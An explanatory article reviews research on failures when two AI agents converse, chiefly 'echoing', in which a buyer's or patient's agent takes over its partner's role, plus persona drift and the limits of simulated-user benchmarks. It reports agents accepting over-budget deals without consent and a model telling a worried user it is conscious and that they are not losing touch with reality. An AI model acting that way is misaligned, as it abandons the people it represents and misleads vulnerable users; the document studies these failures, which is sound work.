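# Failures That Arise When AI Agents Interact With Each Other and That Tests of Single Agents Miss

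## Agent-to-agent conversation and how AI agents are usually tested

An AI agent is a language model that has been given a role, a goal and software tools, and that acts over many steps without a person approving each one. In agent-to-agent conversation, two agents exchange messages with no person taking part, and each one's message is the other's input. The obvious use is in ordinary business, where one agent books or buys for a customer and the other sells for a hotel or a supplier. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but some failures appear only when two agents talk to each other.

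In one conversation recorded in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), an agent running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash had instructions to book a hotel room for a customer, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o sold rooms for the hotel. The hotel's agent quoted $160 for a night in Room 103 with late checkout and asked whether to proceed. The customer's agent replied, "Excellent! I've saved that offer for you." It read the details of the room back as if to a guest, then asked whether it could assist with anything else or whether the hotel's agent would like to finalise the booking. The hotel's agent confirmed the booking, although the customer's agent had never plainly accepted the price and had, in effect, taken on the role of the seller. The sample instructions for the customer's agent set a ceiling of $150 a night, so if this run used them, the booking was also over budget.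 The conversation still met the experiment's measure of completion, which is that a booking exists at the end.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train it further, in a fixed format, to be an assistant that answers people. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for programmers who call the company's Claude models, describes this format. A program sends a list of messages, most of them labelled "user" or "assistant", and the model generates the next assistant message. Anthropic trains its models on alternating user and assistant turns. A separate field holds the system prompt, where whoever deploys the model gives it standing instructions that state its role and goal.

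In the basic form of this service, nothing carries over between calls, so the program resends the whole conversation each time. The model's context is everything sent in one call, including the system prompt, earlier messages, and the results of earlier actions. The model can draw only on this context and what it learned in training.

Tools are functions that the surrounding program can run, such as a search of a room inventory or a command that makes a booking. The developer describes each one to the model by name, purpose and expected inputs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, the program executes it, and the result goes back into the context. In Anthropic's format, the result is part of a message labelled "user". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call the software around the model its scaffolding,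 and describe an agent's usual working cycle as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and planning again. One turn can therefore contain a good deal of hidden activity. In the hotel experiment, a turn covers everything an agent does between receiving a message and answering it, up to a limit of ten calls to the model.

### How two agents are joined

A simple program can connect two agents. It takes the text of the first agent's reply, without the reasoning or tool calls, and puts it in the second agent's context where a human user's message would normally go. It sends the second agent's reply back the same way. Each agent therefore has its own copy of the conversation, in which its own messages are labeled "assistant" and the other agent's messages are labeled "user".

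The hotel agent's role is close to the one it was trained for, since a hotel clerk serves a guest much as an assistant serves a user. The customer's agent gets conflicting signals. Its system prompt describes a buyer, and it has a buyer's tools for evaluating and storing offers, but the conversation has the same form as those in which it learned to serve whoever writes as the user.

Some of the reasoning text that models produce before answering fits this picture. After the hotel had confirmed a booking, a customer's agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway", apparently meaning the hotel's agent, the only party left to address. In another trace, "the user" is the human the agent is supposed to represent. This evidence is only suggestive, as Shekkizhar and colleagues themselves warn that such traces often look like justifications after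 the fact. Developers of testing tools have run into the same bias. LangWatch, which offers software for testing agents, notes in its documentation that its simulated customer reverses the roles internally to work around models' bias towards the assistant role.

### Four arrangements

Much confusion about "multi-agent" results comes from running together set-ups that differ in who is talking and whose interests count.

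| Arrangement | What arrives in the user's place | Whose goals count |
|---|---|---|
| Person and agent | A person's own words | The person's |
| Agent and simulated user | Lines from a script, or from a second language model that plays a customer | Those of one task, which the agent under test should solve |
| Private-goal pair | Messages from another agent | Each side's own; neither side sees the other's |
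| Coordinated team | Sub-tasks from a coordinating agent, or results from its helpers | One shared goal, which the coordinator divides up |

A simulated user and a partner with private goals can look the same in a log, since in both cases two language models exchange messages, but their formal models differ in whether the two sides share a reward. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) models its test as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of several actors who each see part of a shared world. It has a single reward function R, which maps the state of that world to a number between 0 and 1, based for example on whether the customer's phone works again. Shekkizhar and colleagues instead use a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent *i* has an identity, an objective, tools, a policy (the language model itself) and its own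 utility *U*ᵢ. A hotel customer's agent gains a point for every dollar it stays under budget, while the hotel's agent gains from profit. Some deals raise both utilities, such as a more expensive room with amenities that the customer values. Others raise one at the expense of the other, and then no single number can measure whether the conversation went well.

In a coordinated team, one agent splits up the work and hands the pieces to specialised helpers, which generally cannot see the whole task. Reid and colleagues assume that a single organisation controls every agent, but they also describe looser arrangements. A swarm may pursue one goal with nobody in charge, or separate agents for personnel, finance and computer support may each have a standing job while drawing on the same limited resources. This last arrangement closely resembles the pair of agents with private goals, even though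 one company owns all the agents.

### Where agents already deal with each other

Such systems are already in use, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes true multi-agent systems as being at an early stage. It reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, giving it a defined prompt and getting back a defined result, but struggle with long-lived peers that have goals of their own and no clear rank.

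Shared code is the best documented setting. Anthropic uses many agents in parallel to scan open-source software for security flaws, and in the simplest version the agents have no contact with each other. Anthropic also built an experiment in which several agents receive incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, because it had seen similar behaviour in real deployment. That observation is evidence that such conflicts happen outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often.

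In an experiment on agent forums, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared message board, asked them to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, and had them review each other's findings. The group, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. This comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group processed about four times as much text and roughly half of its finds lay outside the directories the separate agents had to search. Inside those directories, the two methods cost about the same per flaw.

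There is more evidence that companies are preparing for agents to handle purchasing than that agents already do. Google, IBM and Cisco have each published standards for messages between agents, which Shekkizhar and colleagues take to be aimed at business transactions. The standards show that firms expect such transactions, but they are little evidence of how many take place now. Anthropic, which sells AI models, thinks it plausible that exchanges between agents will one day outnumber those between people.

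### What the common benchmarks score

The best-known tests of conversational agents use a simulated user. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the agent under test works as a customer-service clerk with tools and a document of company rules, and a second language model plays the customer from written instructions. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, such as changing an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as cancelling a reservation. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its messages contain the information the task required. A program checks the messages by searching for fixed strings.

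To measure reliability, Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. An agent that solves a task four times in five has a pass^1 of 0.8, but a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. This demanding standard applies to the clerk but not to the customer.

τ²-bench comes closer to an encounter between two agents. In its telecom tasks the simulated customer has 30 tools of its own on a mock phone, for instance a switch for airplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. Scoring still rests on the final state: the program checks whether the service is connected. Barres and colleagues are explicit that they are not studying a pure multi-agent problem. They deliberately keep the customer weaker than the agent and restrict it to reacting to requests.

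The current version, *𝜏³-Bench*, keeps this design. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in March 2026 with live voice calls and a banking domain in which the agent must search 698 internal documents. GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, solved about a quarter of the banking tasks. Success on these tasks still means making the correct changes to a database, regardless of how the conversation sounded.

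All of these tests put two language models in conversation and then grade one of them. If the simulated customer starts to talk like a clerk, the designers have reason to treat this as a fault in the test. Barres and colleagues counted the simulated customer's errors of all kinds and found an error rate of 16% in the telecom tasks, with 6% critical errors, compared with 40% and 12% in the older retail tasks. They reduced the errors by tying the customer's behaviour more tightly to its tools. This makes sense if the aim is to grade the clerk fairly, but it also removes much of the freedom that would let a partner with a private goal go wrong.

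The evidence is mixed on how well simulated users stand in for real people. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models trained as assistants make poor simulated users because they write orderly, cooperative requests that real people rarely write. They trained a model on the human side of several hundred thousand logged ChatGPT conversations. When this model played the user in coding and mathematics tasks, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They also found that better assistants made worse simulated users, so one cannot count on newer models to fix the problem.

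Two papers from 2026 run τ-bench with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with human participants on all 165 tasks and keeps the agent and the scoring the same, so that any difference comes from the user. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones. According to the summary in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), it found that agents' success rates differ between simulated and real users.

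*SWE-Together* (2026), a coding benchmark whose simulated user follows the course of real developers' sessions, provides evidence on the other side. Four annotators compared 156 pairs of sessions and had to pick the one with the real user. In 46% of 312 judgments they picked the simulation, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. So a simulated user can seem real to readers, at least when it has a real session to follow. The comparison did not test whether the simulated user draws the same mistakes out of an agent as a person would, which is what matters for a benchmark score.

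### What "emergent" means

Writers on this subject often call such failures emergent, which here means only that the failure appears when agents interact and that testers did not see it when they tested each agent alone. Reid and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. Interaction may make a familiar failure more or less common, or it may produce one that a lone agent could not commit, such as a breakdown in coordination.

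τ²-bench contains a rough measurement of the first kind. Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks once with the agent in control of all the tools, the customer's included, and once with the agent guiding the simulated customer. Success on a single attempt fell by around 20 points for the models of early 2025. The simulator's own critical errors may explain part of this. They are too rare, at 6%, to explain most of it.

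In this sense, whether a failure counts as emergent depends on which tests have been run. Suppose a developer tests the customer's agent from the hotel experiment against a scripted clerk and sees it start talking like hotel staff. The failure would then no longer count as emergent, although the agent had not changed. Shekkizhar and colleagues make the stronger claim that failures of this class cannot be predicted from single-agent performance at all. Showing that the usual benchmarks missed these failures is not enough to establish that claim.

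## What a human participant supplies that a second agent does not

The claim that single-agent tests cannot predict failures between agents depends on an assumption about people. Shekkizhar and colleagues hold that a person grounds and steers a conversation, and that two agents on their own lack these stabilising signals. A stabilising signal is anything a participant contributes that helps return the conversation to its purpose. People do this in several ways. They repair misunderstandings, bring in goals and facts from elsewhere, keep to their own role, decide when to stop, take time to answer, and live with the result. Software can replace some of these contributions easily and others hardly at all.

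### Repair of misunderstandings

Grounding is psychologists' term for the work people do together to make sure each has understood the other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet. The two players must have the same piece in mind and match each other's tempo, loudness and entrances as they go. Both kinds of coordination depend on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that the partners share, which they have to keep updating in a live exchange. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, describes two people, Don and Michael, who arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. Sending the plan does not by itself make it common ground. They may need several more messages before each believes that the other has understood well enough, and if no answer comes, Don may telephone.

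When the customer's agent in the hotel conversation said it had saved the offer, a clerk checking that they understood each other would have asked whether the guest wanted the room.

Language models of 2023 rarely asked clarifying questions. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 conversations between people, drawn equally from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. They had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each message from the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, given the same conversation history. They then counted three grounding acts: asking what the other person meant, acknowledging what they had said, and asking a follow-up question. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one. In the emotional-support conversations, 27.9% of human messages asked a follow-up question,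 compared with 10.8% of the model's. Clarifying questions made up 3.1% of the human messages and none of the model's. Because even people rarely ask them, a few short test conversations could easily fail to show that an agent never does.

Shaikh and colleagues trace part of the gap to preference optimisation, the stage of training in which a model learns from judgments about which of two answers is better. Their figures are mixed, though. After this stage, an open Mistral model tested on the emotional-support data asked follow-up questions in 16.0% of messages, down from 20.0%, but its acknowledgements rose from 12.1% to 19.1%. When they made a simple change to GPT-3.5's prompt, follow-up questions rose to 42.3%, well above the human rate, while clarifying questions, the kind that catch misunderstandings, reached only 1.2%.

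These models are three years old, and their rates may not hold for current ones. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) provides a benchmark of 1,740 tasks that could be used to compare newer models. It also indicates how well software can count grounding acts. GPT-4o-mini labelled them with an average F1 score of 0.75, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels. The 30 conversations in that check included only seven clarifications and ten repairs, so the scores for those two acts are rough.

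A model that plays the customer behaves differently from a human customer. *Lost in Simulation* finds that simulated customers ask more questions than real ones and are more polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* finds that simulated customers lack genuine uncertainty and tend to give all their information at the start. So a second agent may well ask plenty of questions, but its questions seem to come less often from noticing that something doesn't fit.

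### Goals and facts from outside the conversation

A person booking a room knows things that never appear in the transcript and can learn more partway through, by checking a calendar, calling a colleague, or hearing that the trains are on strike. An agent's tools supply some outside facts, such as which rooms are free, but in the hotel experiment no tool lets the customer's agent consult the customer. A traveller can decide on the spot that ten dollars over budget doesn't matter, while the agent has to guess from fixed instructions whether the customer would mind.

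Software can at least remind an agent of its goal. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had three small open models play the customer in τ-bench, and restated the customer's goal to them at the fourth and seventh turns. OpenAI's o1 rated how well each reply fitted the customer's profile and goal, from one to five. Average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4, a useful gain for such a simple change. But a reminder can only repeat what the agent was already given, so if the instructions were wrong or have gone out of date, it keeps the agent working towards the wrong goal.

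### A role that does not bend towards the agent's

Models take on traits from their conversation partners, whereas a human hotel guest does not start offering to finalise bookings because the clerk talks that way. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between two copies of one model and then between different models. They converted every message into 384 numbers representing its content and style, and compared where each model ended up. When different models debated, a model's final messages shifted away from where it ended when debating itself and towards where its partner usually ended. The size of the shift varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved little and drew others towards its own habits, such as commenting on the debate itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

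Ko and Geiping measured wording, discourse traits and stances, not whether an agent forgets whom it represents. Still, some models are much steadier partners than others, which suggests that firmness is not unique to people. Work that Ko and Geiping review argues that people and models influence each other, although the models' output changes more readily than people's opinions.

### Stopping, time and responsibility

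Agents lack most of a person's reasons for ending a conversation. People leave because they have what they came for, have lost patience, or have somewhere else to be. Agents can still have the means to stop. In the hotel experiment, both agents could use a tool to end the conversation at any point, and the program also halted a run once the deal was done or each side had spoken at least twelve times.

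Designers who need conversations to end reliably tend not to let the speakers decide when to stop. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) generated 45,000 conversations between pairs of models. After a set number of turns, a separate model read the latest messages and looked for signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye. Each agent was also limited to 25 turns, so that no conversation could continue indefinitely. This kind of detector recognises a polite ending but cannot tell whether the client got what they needed, and it would probably have passed the hotel conversation.

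The case for slowness and accountability rests on reasoning more than on experiments. A person may take minutes to answer an email, and in that time a colleague can look in, a price can change, or the person can have second thoughts. Two agents can exchange dozens of messages in the same interval. If an error doubles every seven turns, it doubles in 70 seconds when each turn takes ten seconds, and in 35 minutes when each turn takes five minutes. Slowness gives others time to notice the error, though it doesn't remove it. But companies hope to avoid slowness by using agents, so few will want to put it back everywhere. A forced delay before payment is a more likely compromise.

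Accountability gives people a motive to be careful. A traveller who has to pay the bill, or explain it to an employer, has a reason to read the offer twice. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave their agents a substitute for this motive by instructing each one, in its system prompt, to maximise a utility score that measures its performance. Echoing, in which an agent drops its role and speaks as its partner should, still occurred. A stake written into a prompt is one more piece of text in the context, and the rest of the context can outweigh it.

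### An invented example of two agents feeding each other's drift

Besides failing to help, a second agent could make matters worse. The following simple calculation uses made-up numbers to illustrate how.

Let *x* and *y* be the amounts by which two agents have strayed from their roles, with zero meaning perfectly in role. Each turn, an agent keeps a fraction *a* of its own deviation and takes on a fraction *b* of its partner's:

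next *x* = *a*·*x* + *b*·*y*

next *y* = *a*·*y* + *b*·*x*

Take *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, and let *x* start at 0.1. The outcome then depends on how the partner behaves.

| Partner | Factor per turn | *x* after ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Always exactly in role (*y* = 0) | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| A second agent that also starts at 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| A person who pushes back (*y* = −0.5*x*) | 0.65 | 0.001 |

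The agent recovers without help when its partner is steady. When it is paired with another agent that is just as impressionable, it gets worse every turn, although neither agent would drift further alone. The person does better than the steady partner because they push back against each deviation, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65.

Adding and subtracting the two equations shows that each turn multiplies the sum *x* + *y* by *a* + *b*, here 1.1, and the difference *x* − *y* by *a* − *b*, here 0.5. The agents therefore soon deviate by the same amount, and that amount grows. If one agent starts at 0.1 and the other starts in role, both have reached about 0.13 after ten turns.

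These results depend on *a* + *b* being greater than 1. With *b* = 0.15 the factor is 0.95, and the drift also dies out between two agents, only more slowly. If one agent takes on a fraction *b*₁ of its partner's deviation and the other takes on *b*₂, the long-run factor is *a* + √(*b*₁*b*₂). If one agent ignores its partner, so that *b*₂ = 0, the factor falls to 0.8, the same as with a partner who never leaves their role. Ko and Geiping's debates suggest that real pairs are unequal. If so, a second agent that is hard to influence might supply some of the stability usually credited to a person.

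The person in the table has to notice and resist the problem every time. A person who goes along with the agent and answers with *y* = *x* produces the same factor of 1.1 as the second agent.

### Evidence that drift levels off

The common expectation is that drift accumulates as a conversation gets longer. Dongre and colleagues report that it settles at a steady level instead. At each turn they compared the test model's probabilities for its next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same history and the original goal. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. They describe its course with a recurrence:

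next *D* = *D* + *g*(*D*) + *η* − *δ*

Here *D* is the current divergence, *g* is a systematic push up or down, *η* is random noise of limited size, and *δ* is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If *g* pushes downwards whenever *D* is high, *D* fluctuates around a level where the pushes cancel out.

In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as three bullet points in formal academic prose, while receiving new instructions to be chattier and add personal anecdotes. In the other, the three open models played τ-bench customers. Neither task produced runaway growth in divergence. For the τ-bench customers, average divergence was between 5.8 and 6.9, and reminders lowered it by 6% to 12%.

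The evidence for a restoring force is weaker than it looks. Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in *D* from one turn to the next on the current value of *D*, and interpreted a negative slope as a pull back towards the steady level. But pure noise around a constant average would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. Four of their six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25. Another is −2.44, which would literally mean that the swings get wider every turn. They also say that reminders consistently lowered *D*, but its estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 when reminders were added. These objections don't undermine the observation that divergence did not keep climbing over short runs in older and mostly small models.

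The τ-bench experiment also leaves out the way drift can pass back and forth between two agents. Dongre and colleagues held the service agent's replies fixed so that they could compare customers on equal terms. A customer's drift therefore could not change what the agent said next, and the agent could not pass any drift back. This matches the case of the steady partner in the invented example, where drift shrinks anyway.

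Drift can level off even when agents influence each other. Suppose each agent also receives a small push of 0.02 away from its role every turn, perhaps from awkward instructions. With *a* = 0.8, a single agent facing a steady partner settles at a deviation of 0.02 / (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. Two agents that each take on a tenth of the other's deviation settle at 0.02 / (1 − 0.8 − 0.1) = 0.2. Each agent's drift stops growing, but it ends up twice as far from its role as it would with the steady partner. A tester who looked only for drift that keeps growing would miss this.

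### Whether a person would have corrected the failure

Shekkizhar and colleagues write that a failure like the one in the hotel conversation is unlikely when a person takes part, and that the person would typically correct it. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot confirm it because all 66 configurations pair two agents.

In most conversations between a person and an agent, the person is the customer and the agent serves them. Replacing the customer's agent with a person adds human judgment, but it also removes the agent more prone to echoing and leaves the one whose role is closest to its training. If echoing then disappears, either change could be the reason. Separating them would take an experiment that varies only the partner, such as one where a customer's agent deals sometimes with a human clerk and sometimes with a hotel's agent.

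Luo and Laban give a reason to suspect that echoing has causes other than the absence of a human. Their software stores the conversation as a neutral record of who said what, and before each turn it relabels every line as the agent's own or its partner's. They compared this with giving the agent a standard transcript with role labels, using 50 invented clients, three conversations each, and three models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus). Human checkers found no echoing with relabelling, although no human had joined the conversations. The comparison may overstate the benefit of relabelling. In the hotel experiment, echoing occurred even though each agent already had its own version of the history, so relabelling may fix only echoing caused by a confusing transcript.

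### What happens when real people replace simulated ones

The two studies that ran τ-bench with real customers are the closest available tests, although neither looks for echoing.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 human participants with 31 user simulators. When the agent made a mistake, people pushed back, whereas simulated customers tended to change course quietly. Simulated customers were also more cooperative and more uniform, and the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On the study's 0-to-100 scale of likeness to real users, separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

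Reactions to errors matter most for repair, and for some models the gap from people there was among the smaller ones. GPT-5.1 scored 88.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6, compared with 93.5 between groups of people, but Qwen3-235B scored only 56.3. The widest gap was in communication style, where people scored 87 and no simulator in the main comparison scored above 61. These scores come largely from word lists and pattern matching applied to whole groups of conversations. They show that people complain more and switch plans differently, but they don't measure how often a complaint led the agent to recover.

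*Lost in Simulation* comes closer to answering that question. It chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The simulated success rate therefore averages 50% by construction. With participants from the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty and ran in opposite directions. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people on tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, but in only 39.0% on tasks it had solved three times in five. Part of the rise on the hardest tasks would have appeared in any second measurement, because an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes solves. Even so, people seem to have helped the agent succeed in some conversations and caused it to fail in others.

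The agent's success rate also depends on who the person is. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among speakers in the second group aged 55 and over, the rate was 33.4%. A person's corrections can help only if the agent understands them. Changing the model that plays the customer can matter about as much as bringing in a person. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) compares human and simulated customers along ten dimensions of behaviour and also finds consistent differences.

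If stabilising means helping the agent reach the right final state, these results count against the simple version of the claim, since a cooperative model is often easier to work with than a human. But a cooperative partner also lets odd remarks pass, as the hotel's agent did, so agents can complete most of their tasks while rarely correcting misunderstandings. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly found that 93% of their conversations ended in a completed deal, whether or not an agent had kept its role.

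Both studies also leave out, by design, several of the things a human contributes. The participants were volunteers or paid workers who played a customer from written instructions, with goals taken from the same text as the simulator's. They had no use for the goods and lost nothing from a bad purchase. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about repair and manner, but almost none about outside knowledge or accountability. A real traveller might stabilise the interaction more than these participants did, or might just be more impatient.

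### When people make drift worse

Some of the most detailed evidence on drift concerns conversations with users who push the model out of character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations (the internal numbers a model computes while writing) of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B as each model played 275 characters, ranging from consultants to ghosts, and as it answered normally. The axis is the direction from the average character's activations to the normal assistant's. A response's position along it shows how closely the model is behaving like its usual self.

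They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to their assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The further a model was from that persona, the more often it gave a harmful answer to the next question, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. One user, whose family was worried about them, kept insisting that Qwen was conscious, and Qwen eventually told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality."

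In the main experiment, the language models Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users, each taking the part of a person with a backstory. Lu and colleagues have therefore shown only that one model can destabilise another by sending the kind of messages a vulnerable person might write, and they say that a study with humans is still needed.

Lu and colleagues' analysis of what moves a model fits the idea of mutual influence rather well. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. They conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written and much less on where it was before. In the invented example, *b* would be large and *a* small, although the user's message reflects everything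 that came earlier. This dependence on the latest message also means that recovery can be quick. When they told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, a few ordinary how-to questions brought it back into its normal range, and it then refused a request about fake passports in half of the runs. A second agent can send such questions as well as a person can.

This may not apply to an agent that represents a customer. A chatbot fails when it leaves the assistant persona, but an agent meant to act as a buyer fails when it starts acting like someone who serves, which probably means moving closer to that persona. Training or software that anchors a model more firmly as an assistant could therefore make it safer as a chatbot but worse as a buyer.

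Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, collected 57 long coding sessions between real developers and Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. At various points, they copied the conversation and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best. A fresh model tends to say it has no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python and explain why. They tested 23 models on one session with 1,242 user turns. On a three-point scale of how assistant-like the answers were, 17 of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after meaningless text of the same length. The shift was often present at the first measurement and did not grow.

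A person took part throughout that session, and the drift happened anyway. This is weaker evidence against human steering than it may seem. The developer was trying to get software written and had no reason to care whether the model would claim a favourite language. Most of the 23 models also received a transcript of another model's session, so none of the developer's corrections had been addressed to them. The drifted context also did no obvious harm to the work, since it improved tool-call accuracy when the models continued the same task. In plain chat, however, it led them to ignore formatting instructions and write longer responses.

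Ding and colleagues reversed the change in nearly all the models they measured by inserting one short exchange that reminded the model what it was and showed the kind of answer expected. Control versions with other content suggest that part of the effect came from the interruption itself. Because the inserted exchange was fixed text, this reversal also did not require an attentive person.

In many companies the human will be a supervisor who only approves what two agents have agreed. This person has the outside knowledge, the authority to stop and the responsibility, but these affect the agents only if the supervisor reads the exchange and objects. Someone with 200 approvals left at the end of a shift may do neither. In the invented example, if the supervisor approves everything, the deviations still grow by a factor of 1.1 each turn. A supervisor who reads the exchange at every seventh turn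 and halves both deviations would keep them from growing over time, because seven turns multiply a deviation by only 1.95.

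## Agents that take over their partner's role

Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded more than 2,500 conversations, including the hotel conversation in which a customer's agent began to talk like a clerk, to find out how common such reversals are. They note that CAMEL, a 2023 framework in which models with assigned roles work on a task together, already had trouble with "role flipping". The problem nevertheless attracted little systematic study. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), a 2024 paper by Li and colleagues found a more general drift away from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Choi and colleagues also examined identity drift in conversations between agents in 2024.

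### How the experiment worked

The 66 pairings match 22 customer models with three seller models: GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro. The customer models were made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and those that can reason before answering are counted separately at low, medium and high effort. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

In three sales settings, one agent books a hotel room, buys a car or orders supplies for a company, and the other tries to earn as much as it can. Each side keeps its tools and scoring formula private. In a fourth setting, a patient's agent talks to a doctor's agent during a check-up, with no price to negotiate. The doctor's score depends on factors such as reviewing the patient's history and ordering tests, while the patient's score depends on having concerns addressed and understanding the advice.

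GPT-4o then read the completed conversations and decided whether an agent had stepped out of its role and, if so, which agent and in which message it first happened. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 91% of 150 conversations, though other models used as judges flagged more echoing.

A test that only checks for completion would pass 93% of all runs, including those with reversed roles. Shekkizhar and colleagues left the failed runs out of their analysis, so that figure does not show whether echoing affects the chance of a deal.

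If 2,500 conversations were spread evenly, each pairing would have about 38, split across four settings and three wordings of the prompt. Averages over many pairings are therefore much more reliable than the rate for one model in one setting under one prompt.

### How often agents changed roles

Echoing rates in the three sales settings ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the model. The table gives the percentage of completed conversations that had echoing. Ranges show the lowest and highest rates across the three settings, and the Llama figures are averages.

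| Customer model | Sales settings | Medical check-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% for the Gemini-2.5 models |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | None found |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.1% | None found |

Larger or more capable models were not reliably better at keeping their roles. The two Llama models, which are small or old by 2025 standards, kept theirs better than many commercial models. The setting mattered a lot for some models and hardly at all for others. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply orders, and the rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro also varied by about 43 points between settings.

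Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Models with reasoning switched on echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models without it. These averages cover different sets of models, since some, such as Llama 3.1, have no reasoning setting. But Shekkizhar and colleagues also compared the two settings within the models that offer both, and reasoning did not stop the failure there either. The rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort (32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9%).

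Most models echoed less often in the medical setting. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps agents stay in their roles. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception and echoed more often as a patient than as a buyer. Echoing is harder to recognise in this setting, because a patient who goes over the doctor's advice may just be cooperating. In one clear case, though, a patient's agent running on Gemini-2.5-Flash told the doctor that "your diabetes might not be as well-controlled as we'd like" and then interpreted its own blood pressure. The doctor's agent thanked it for the details and explained the same numbers.

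On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, with a median of 8. Conversations with echoing lasted an average of 9.6 turns, and those without it 8.7. Most agents that echoed therefore did so near the end, when the two sides were confirming terms and saying goodbye. Shekkizhar and colleagues take the increase over time as a hint that role instructions have less influence as the context grows. The stage of the deal could explain it just as well, because many of the phrases used to close a sale are the seller's. An experiment could test the two explanations by having the agents negotiate several bookings in a row, so that some closings come early and others late. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which rarely echoed, also don't fit the pattern, because when they did echo, they began at around turns 3 and 4.

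### A car sale in reverse

In one conversation, an agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro was buying a car from a dealer's agent running on GPT-4o. The dealer's agent offered a 2024 Toyota RAV4 for $35,500 and a backup camera for another $500. The buyer's agent then replied as if it were the seller. It said, "I can include the backup camera for you", praised the car, and promised to keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent answered that this sounded like a great deal and started the paperwork.

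The buyer's agent asked for $1,000 off, but phrased the request as if it were a seller offering a concession. The dealer's agent agreed to the discount.

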